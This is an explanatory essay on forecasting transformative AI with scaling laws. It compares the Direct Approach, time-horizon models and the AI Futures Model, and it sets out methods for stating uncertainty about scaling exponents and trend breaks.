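In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential and catastrophic risks. Some of the questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, and Hadshar, working with the institute, put those answers into the 2023 version of the model. She then compared the results with the same groups' answers when asked directly about transformative AI.

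| | Epoch AI, 2023 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference between the dates than any other input, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The scaling law was the same in all three columns, so the superforecasters' median came 29 years later with no change to the exponents.

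The gap between 53% and 3.75% is harder to interpret. The direct question defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. The model estimates only whether enough compute is available to train a sufficiently good imitator of human experts. Someone could accept every input and still doubt that imitation means competence, or that competent AI would make the economy grow so fast. The model also used Epoch AI's values for everything the tournament had not covered. The gap is therefore good evidence that the superforecasters did not share the model's other assumptions, but it doesn't show which ones they rejected.

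Forecasters' projections of spending have been much too low. They expected growth of 6–11% a year, which amounts to at most 37% over three years. Epoch AI has since found that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would amount to 43-fold over the same period. Forecasters had argued that the cost of the largest runs seemed stuck at around $10 million and that funding might become harder to get. One team cited Chinchilla and did not expect GPT-4 to be much larger, because data would limit the size of models. In that case, a correction to the scaling laws made the forecast worse by lowering expected spending.

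Epoch AI's own 2023 range for spending growth was also too low, though by much less. The growth rates are the only part of the Direct Approach that events have properly tested. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it had not arrived by then does little to discredit the forecast. An early arrival would not count against the compute requirement either, because the method gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. The Direct Approach also has no input for reinforcement learning, which has made models much more capable without lowering their pretraining loss.

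### Time horizons if compute slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* starts from METR's time horizons instead of loss. It assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If training and experiments keep their shares of the budget, then after a short adjustment:

horizon growth = h × (1 + m) × compute growth

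Growth rates here are in logarithms. The constant h, which serves as a scaling exponent, is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. The constant m is the algorithmic progress that comes with each 1% of growth in compute for experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates, so the researchers infer that h is constant. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

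They checked this on two public families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, with h at about 0.45. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line levelled off slightly at the top.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps growing at its historical rate. On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability comes in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it comes seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

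The delay grows quickly if h also falls. If compute growth halves when a milestone is two years away on the old trend, the milestone takes four years instead. If h also drops by a fifth, it takes five. The researchers ran a version in which h declines as compute rises, which fitted the two model families slightly better than a constant h. In that version, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. A rising h would shorten the delays.

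They also assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result only slightly. They estimate that halving compute growth while the workforce kept growing would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers whose numbers and ability grew with each new model would change the result much more.

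The predicted slowdown is not expected until about 2028, so the main prediction is untested. The assumption of a constant seven-month doubling time already fits poorly with the recent doubling time of four months. With the old constants, compute would have to be growing 1.75 times as fast as before to produce that rate, but faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Either h or m has risen, or something outside the equation is contributing.

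The assumed doubling time affects the delay as well as the trend. If the horizon was five hours in late 2025 and doubles every four months, it would reach one month in mid-2027. The projected slowdown would not have begun by then, so it would not delay that milestone.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a 2025 scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when several stages of that process will arrive. At the Automated Coder stage, a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the later Superhuman AI Researcher stage, human researchers become unnecessary too.

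The December 2025 version estimates the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then extrapolates METR's trend to find the effective compute required. It allows for slowing growth in compute and staff, and for AI speeding up the research. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its developers, each chose their own parameter values, many of which they describe as intuitive guesses.

The doubling difficulty growth factor determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If it is 1, every doubling of the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, and if it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller proportional increase than the last. The table assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate, that the next doubling takes four months and that reaching an Automated Coder will take twelve more doublings.

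| Factor | Time for twelve doublings | Time to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 64 months | never |
| 1.00 | 48 months | never |
| 0.95 | 37 months | 80 months |
| 0.90 | 29 months | 40 months |
| 0.80 | 19 months | 20 months |

The middle rows are barely distinguishable from the data. After three doublings, a factor of 0.95 would have shortened the doubling time from 4.0 months to 3.4, and noise in a few estimates of long horizons could easily hide that change.

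The AI Futures Project prefers a factor below 1 because, if AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, the horizon has to become infinite at some finite level of ability. Kokotajlo considered that the faster recent trend might be the start of this faster-than-exponential growth, but leaned towards attributing it to a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning. That expansion could also explain why other benchmarks had sped up, although they are not expected to grow faster than exponentially.

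With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential trend moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. An exponential trend with the recent four-month doubling time gave 2030. So once Kokotajlo assumed a faster current rate, changing the shape of the curve delayed the forecast by one year instead of five.

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) found the model even more sensitive. Changing the growth factor alone could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because the time horizon is too loosely defined. Kwa also objects that a model with 33 parameters is hard to understand and easy to overfit.

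Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute and never quite reaches 100%. Humans do the remaining tasks, so they slow progress less as AI's share rises. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, under assumptions Kwa chose to be conservative.

This model's version of the exponent sets how quickly more effective compute turns into automation. Over the range Kwa considers plausible, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 1,000 and 240 million times the effective compute. At the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years without any speed-up from automation. In Kwa's sensitivity tests, this parameter and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find moved the date most. The other parameters had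 modest effects.

The simpler model narrows the range of dates but leaves the main uncertainty, which is how effective compute relates to useful work. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. The model probably cannot be tested on past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### A year of revisions

The December 2025 model replaced the AI 2027 model, which had forecast faster progress. With median parameters, the older model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, in January 2027, and the newer model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller benefit from early automation, and about one year each to updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments. Most of the revision came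 from modelling choices rather than new evidence about AI.

New evidence soon led to earlier forecasts. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon, measured at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. On an exponential trend, that change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

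*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. It said that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It also said that disagreements about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. It added two other ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

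The uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Raising the required uplift to 32 would add only about four months. The starting uplift matters more, since the same calculation takes 44 months from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value.

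All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the forecast again in November, in response to METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model, published less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now thought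 one would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This median was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

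Selecting the rare simulations that fit a surprising observation is reasonable if the model has the right structure and the wrong parameters. If the structure is wrong, the selected simulations may match the acceleration for the wrong reason. The forecasters considered both possibilities and reached no strong conclusion. The result also depends on METR's very uncertain attribution of the speed-up to AI. If a late expansion of reinforcement learning explains much of the speed-up, the case for such an early date is considerably weaker.

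The group also checked its original scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%. The original scenario was therefore too fast, but according to the group's November estimate, the slower model that replaced it was too slow by a larger margin.

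Lifland had allowed for unknown errors in the December 2025 model by moving the forecast date for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032. A similar adjustment had improved the previous forecast. This time the largest known error had already made the model's date too late, so the adjustment probably made the forecast worse.

### When thresholds matter more than exponents

The Direct Approach and the time-horizon models differ in which assumption matters most, and the size of the exponent explains much of the difference. In the Direct Approach, where the exponent is about 0.15, raising the threshold for text length tenfold multiplies the compute required by about three million. In the time-horizon models, where the corresponding value is about 0.45, raising the time-horizon threshold tenfold multiplies it by only 160. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the delay is 6.5 years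 in the Direct Approach and 2.2 years in the time-horizon models.

A forecaster using the Direct Approach should work on the threshold before refining the exponent. In the reruns, plausible changes to the threshold and the slowdown factor moved the median by 6 to 43 years, while refitting the scaling law moved it by 10. A forecaster using time horizons should start with the shape of the curve. Changing it moved the forecast by five years in Kokotajlo's version and by up to 21 in Kwa's test, whereas cutting the required horizon to a third brings the forecast forward by only about six months at current rates.

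Input growth affects forecasts in both kinds of model, but the size of the effect depends on when growth changes. With the tournament inputs, spending growth and algorithmic progress were slower from the start, which delayed the median forecast by 16 to 29 years. The projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute begins only after several more years of fast growth, and it delays milestones by two to seven years. Slower projected growth in compute and staff moved the AI Futures Model's forecast about one year later.

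### Models as conditional illustrations

The people who build these models usually defend them as illustrations of what would follow from stated assumptions. Epoch AI presents the Direct Approach this way, and the study of compute slowdowns describes its OpenAI scenario as primarily illustrative. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. A model used like this can be informative even if its date turns out to be wrong, because someone who rejects the date can find the parameter responsible and change it.

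Comparing two runs of the same model is probably safer than relying on the date from one run, because an error that shifts both runs equally cancels out. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures takeoff model to study a proposal that companies wait before using a new frontier model for their own research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with a slightly older model during the wait. An error in how much AI contributes to research would not cancel out, since a wait would barely matter if AI contributed little.

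The defence is less convincing when the condition is the main uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu state that their result requires the scaling laws to hold over many more orders of magnitude. If readers do not know whether the laws will hold for another eleven orders of magnitude, they learn little about the date from a model that assumes this. Conditions also make forecasts harder to grade. If governments or companies slow AI development, a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrives after 2027 will not by itself show that the AI Futures Project was wrong.

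## How forecasters can state uncertainty about the exponent

A forecaster who doubts that one exponent will hold can assign probabilities to several exponents and report the chance that AI capability crosses a threshold by a given date. This can matter a lot for risk estimates, because a single best guess can leave out an outcome that would change someone's plans.

In the running example, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the threshold is a halving of the reducible loss. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at that threshold, and safeguards against it will take 5.5 years to build. If the exponent is fixed at 0.05, models cross the threshold after 6.0 years, so there is no chance of crossing before the safeguards are ready. If exponents of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 are equally likely, models cross after 7.5, 6.0 or 5.0 years respectively. Only the last comes before the safeguards are ready,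 so the chance is one third. If crossing without safeguards would cause serious harm one time in ten, the estimated risk of that harm rises from zero to 3.3%, even though the central estimate of the crossing time is still 6.0 years.

The three equally likely values are a guess. Forecasters can use several methods to replace them with a distribution based on evidence, but the methods that try to cover more of the uncertainty have less evidence to support them.

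### Refitting on resampled runs

The bootstrap is the method that needs the least compute. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from the 240 in their main Chinchilla fit, allowing repeats, and refitted the law. They did this 4,000 times, and the spread of the results gave a standard error of 0.02 for both α and β. If the errors in α and β are independent, the compute exponent of 0.178 has a standard error of about 0.007.

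A bootstrap can understate uncertainty without any visible sign. The Chinchilla study's bootstrap used a fitting program that stopped too early, so in every resample the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the fits agreed almost perfectly. A replication's 80% interval for the allocation exponent was about 50 times as wide as the original study's.

Even a correct bootstrap takes the formula and the list of eligible runs as given, and measures only how much the fit depends on which of those runs were sampled. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five runs they had excluded, the compute exponent rose by about two and a half standard errors, to 0.196. Some published intervals leave out even more. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) resampled the held-out test results 10,000 times but kept the fitted laws fixed, and it states that its intervals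 exclude the uncertainty from random seeds and from the fitting.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses conformal bands, whose width is based on a law's errors on runs that weren't used to fit it. A 90% band is wide enough to have contained about 90% of those errors. This method doesn't assume a particular noise distribution, but the band is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a run with a million times the compute.

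Mlodozeniec and Frei instead report the range of predictions among all the nearly optimal fits. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates a limit on how well any fit in each box could match the data, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a nearly optimal fit. For a law with three parameters, computing each end of the range took less than a minute. For the five-parameter Chinchilla formula, guaranteeing the range at a tight tolerance needed more computation than they had available. The range has no probabilities attached, so a forecaster could not use it to calculate the chance of crossing the threshold within 5.5 years.

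### A joint distribution for the exponent and the floor

Bayesian methods give probabilities. The forecaster starts with a prior, a distribution over the parameters before seeing the runs, and updates it by how well each set of values fits them. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes the procedure for a power law with a floor. The researchers set priors for the floor, the exponent and the training noise, then use a sampling program to draw many plausible combinations. Each draw defines a curve, which they evaluate at the target scale. The share of curves that beat a baseline is the probability of beating it. To predict a single run instead of the average of many, they add random noise to each draw.

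They chose a sampler that handles strong correlations among the parameters, which can greatly affect a forecast. In the earlier example, three pairs of floor and exponent fitted the same pilot runs almost equally well and predicted a loss of 1.815 after 5.5, 6.0 and 6.6 years. A forecaster who combined the same three floors and three exponents freely would get times from 3.7 to 9.9 years. Most of that range comes from combinations that are inconsistent with the pilot runs.

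For lower targets, the joint distribution still gives a wide range of dates. The same three pairs reach a loss of 1.75 up to eight years apart. The forecast then depends largely on the prior for the floor, because the runs provide so little information about it. A forecaster should therefore repeat the calculation with a different prior and report both results. The method also assumes one curve shape, and more sampling cannot correct the error if that shape is wrong.

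### Averaging over curve shapes

In tests by Caballero and colleagues, the broken power law extrapolated best on most tasks, but each of the other formulas did best on some image tasks. Epoch AI similarly found that several curves fitted to capability trends predicted later results about equally well. A forecaster can average the predictions of several curves instead of choosing one.

A standard way to set the weights, which *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) uses for comparison, is to score each model's past forecasts:

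w_k = p_k / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K)

Here p_k is the product of the probability densities that model k gave to each result before it was known. A model that often gave high probability to what happened gets more weight.

Because the scores multiply, a small advantage grows quickly. If two models start with equal weight and one gives each new result a density 10% higher than the other does, the better model's weight reaches 78% after 13 results (the number of models in OpenAI's loss series) and 99% after 50. These weights would be reasonable if the past tests resembled the forecast, but the tests usually cover a much shorter period. The four time-horizon curves compared earlier barely differ after six months but are up to 19-fold apart after two years. Weights based on six-month forecasts are therefore weak evidence about which curve to trust over two years.

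Equal weights are the obvious alternative, and they often perform surprisingly well. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best weighting schemes often adapt little or not at all to the data, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work showing that even ideal weights often improve too little on equal ones to offset that error.

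Breaks complicate this advice. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) simulated data whose behaviour changed partway through. Two methods that estimated weights from only the latest 20 or 40 observations held up better than the simple average, but few AI series are long enough to use them. OpenAI's 13 losses, for example, are too few for even the shorter window. Equal weights are probably the better default for now, but the forecaster still has to decide which curves to include. If the four time-horizon curves have equal weight, the chance of more than 400-fold growth in two years is 50%. Dropping the hyperbola lowers it to 33%.

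### Learning from synthetic curves

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a prior that covers several curve shapes instead of choosing one. They wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks at random places, and some fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent. They trained a transformer on 1.6 million examples to take the early part of a curve and give a probability distribution for the rest. The trained model forecasts a new curve in one pass, and it allows for breaks in the curve without anyone having to specify how many.

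The researchers compared this network with formulas fitted in the usual way, which give a single prediction. The table shows the average error in the logarithm of the result, where 0.03 is about 3%.

| Curves | Power law with a floor | Broken power law | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-recognition curves | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 44 language curves | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| 192 curves from public language models | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
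| 16 double-descent curves | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |

The network's uncertainty estimates were also mostly better than those of conventional Bayesian versions of the formulas. On the image tasks, the network assigned the actual results about 1.4 times the probability density that the best of these versions did. The conventional versions used only 150 samples each, but increasing that to as many as 3,000 improved them little.

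The network did less well on pretraining loss, the quantity that matters most to a forecaster using scaling laws. On the language-model losses within the second row, its error was 0.0013, compared with 0.0010 for the simple power law with a floor. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that a prior full of complicated shapes makes the predictions worse. In a separate test, adding random breaks to the prior clearly helped on image tasks and public language models but not on the language curves.

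A more serious limitation for long-range forecasters is that Lee and colleagues never trained the network to predict a new break after a falling segment. They argue that almost anything could happen after such a break, so allowing for one would produce excessive uncertainty and poor predictions. That choice is sensible for predicting the next part of a measured curve, but the network's intervals therefore leave out the possibility that a falling curve will change form, which forecasters most need to consider over ten years.

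The network can help plan the pilot runs. Starting from four observations, Lee and colleagues repeatedly added a measurement where the network's predictions were least certain. The predictions improved steadily and were generally better than those of the other methods.

### A yearly chance of a break

A forecaster who wants to allow for a break that doesn't show in the data has to assume how often breaks occur and what follows them. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends in machine learning* does this for training compute. In each simulated future, compute doubles about every six months until some date, then returns to the slower pace of Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement. The distribution of those dates combines three scenarios with weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The weights are best guesses, and a public notebook lets readers substitute their own.

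The same approach works for the exponent. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a break, with at most one before the threshold. The break is equally likely to double the exponent or halve it, whatever its starting value. The floor is known and effective compute still grows tenfold a year. If the threshold would otherwise fall in year T and the break comes in year b, the new date is:

(T + b)/2 if the exponent doubles, and 2T − b if it halves

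With a starting exponent of 0.05, a break after two years moves the date from 6.0 years to either 4.0 or 10.0. Averaging over all possible break dates gives these probabilities:

| Starting exponent | Yearly chance of a break | Within 4 years | Within 5.5 years | After more than 8 years | After more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06 | none | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
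| 0.05 | 10% | 9% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06 | 10% | 8% | 39% | 18% | 10% |

The median is 6.0 years in every row. Adding breaks to the three exponents raises the chance of crossing before the safeguards are ready by only six percentage points, because some breaks delay a crossing that would otherwise have come before then. The tails change more, with the chance of crossing within four years rising from zero to 8% and the chance of waiting more than ten years rising from zero to 10%. If one in ten crossings before the safeguards are ready causes harm, the estimated risk of harm in that period rises to 3.9%.

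The size of the break affects these tails even more than its frequency does. If a break raised the exponent by a quarter or cut it by a fifth, the chance of crossing within four years would again be zero, as would the chance of waiting more than ten. The chance of crossing within 5.5 years would be 34%. Doubling is probably too high for the upper case, since moving from LSTMs to transformers raised the exponent only about 1.4-fold in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A halving is easier to imagine if developers have to repeat their training text many times.

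### Break rates from a short history

The figure of 10% needs some support. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past frequency. If S events occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is:

(1 + t/T)^(−(S+1))

The estimate assumes that events arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and it uses a prior that gives the same answer whether the forecaster counts in months or years. The extra 1 acts as an imaginary event, which keeps the estimate above zero when no events have happened. If the forecaster starts the record at the first event, they don't count that event, because the record was certain to contain it.

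| What the forecaster counts | Breaks counted | Years of history | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breaks in the pretraining exponent since 2020 | 0 | 7 | 13% | 46% |
| The same, plus OpenAI's 2026 bend | 1 | 7 | 23% | 71% |
| Breaks since the transformer arrived in 2017 | 0 | 9.5 | 10% | 39% |
| Breaks in the trend of METR's time horizons since 2019 | 1 | 8 | 21% | 67% |

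A constant 10% a year amounts to 47% over six years, so the running example roughly matches the first row. With 20% a year, the chance of crossing within 5.5 years would be 43% instead of 39%, and the chance of waiting more than ten years would be 17%. With 5% a year, those chances would be 36% and 5%.

Forecasters can reasonably disagree about which row to use. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sharp bend in OpenAI's losses, but gw explains it as a one-off recovery from two years of delay. If gw is right, the bend is not a break in the exponent. A better fit from a bent line is also not enough to establish a break. In a LessWrong discussion called *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant proposes checking whether two line segments fit better than a single line. Another replies that they always will, because the extra parameter can absorb the last data point. A fair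 test has to penalize the extra parameter or check the prediction on later results.

Even in hindsight, forecasters can't always tell how many times a trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* finds strong evidence that compute growth slowed at some point in the past decade. Its preferred date is 2018, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019, but the estimated growth rates and date depend on which models the analysis includes.

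Longer histories of other technologies bring similar problems. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examines the record for the tallest structure, which jumped with the Pyramid of Djoser. The next pyramid also looks like a jump, but it is unclear which trend to compare it with after the first one. AI Impacts notes that a jump is often just the start of a change in the growth rate, which is the more basic event. In those cases, forecasters who count every record above the old trend would count one break several times.

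Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula gives probabilities that are too high when the history is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. In the first and third rows, the estimate comes entirely from the imaginary event. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a more informed prior where one is available. For scaling exponents, such a prior could use the likely causes of a break. Someone who expects developers to run out of new text around 2030 should put more of the probability near that date and on a lower exponent, instead of spreading it evenly.

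### When a simple trend is enough

There is a good case for leaving most of this out of a short-range forecast, because two teams made accurate predictions without a model of breaks. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), a single fitted law accurately predicted three runs with twice the compute of the largest run in the fit. Videau and colleagues used one formula to predict 112 held-out high-compute runs, with an average error of 0.6%.

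The arithmetic supports them at that range. Suppose a developer plans a run with five times the compute of the last one. In the running example, compute takes 0.7 years to grow that much. At 10% a year, the chance of a break in that time is 7%. Even if the exponent halved on the first day, the reducible loss would end up only 4% higher than forecast, which is probably less than the developer's other errors.

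The objection for longer forecasts is that the intervals become too wide to use. With three possible exponents and no breaks, every forecast date is 5.0 to 7.5 years ahead. If the model allows breaks, an 80% interval runs from about 4.2 to 10 years. Someone deciding when to have safeguards ready may find an interval that wide unhelpful. Most of the extra width comes from assumptions about breaks that nobody has observed, and a complicated model can make those guesses look like measurements.

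But a narrow interval that ignores breaks is no better supported, because it assumes a break rate of zero, which is also a guess. Whether the wider interval is useful depends on the decision. If a government would start work on safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing within four years exceeded 5%, using the break model would change its decision, because the chance rises from zero to 8%. Modelling breaks would make no difference if the government would act only above 50%. A forecaster can check this with a rough calculation before building a detailed model.

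### What a forecast should report

Many published scaling laws don't come with enough information for anyone else to work out their uncertainty. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or training FLOP, and only 13 trained any model with more than two billion parameters. The survey provides a checklist covering the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting method. A long-range forecast needs those details and a few more:

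| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Range fitted | Pilot runs covering two orders of magnitude of compute |
| Distance extrapolated | Six orders of magnitude beyond the largest run |
| Central date and interval | 6.0 years, with an 80% interval of 4.2 to 10 years |
| Assumed breaks | 10% a year, doubling or halving the exponent |
| Rival curves | Floors of 1.628 and 1.732, with exponents of 0.04 and 0.06 |
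| Input growth | Effective compute grows tenfold a year |

The interval in the table treats the floor as known, so the forecaster should give the rival curves' dates next to it. The forecaster should also say which result would change the forecast and when it could arrive. For example, with a known floor of 1.69, a run at a thousand times the compute of the largest pilot should have a loss of 1.880, 1.867 or 1.855 for exponents of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.005 and there has been no break, a loss of 1.867 would raise the probability of the middle exponent from a third to about 90%.

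The same run would barely help distinguish the rival curves with different floors. Their predicted losses are 1.865 and 1.869, both well within the measurement error. Even at a million times the pilot's compute, neighbouring curves differ by less than 0.01. If a forecaster is mainly unsure about the floor, more precise measurements or pilot runs over a wider range would therefore help more than waiting three years for one larger model, which would barely reduce the forecast's uncertainty.
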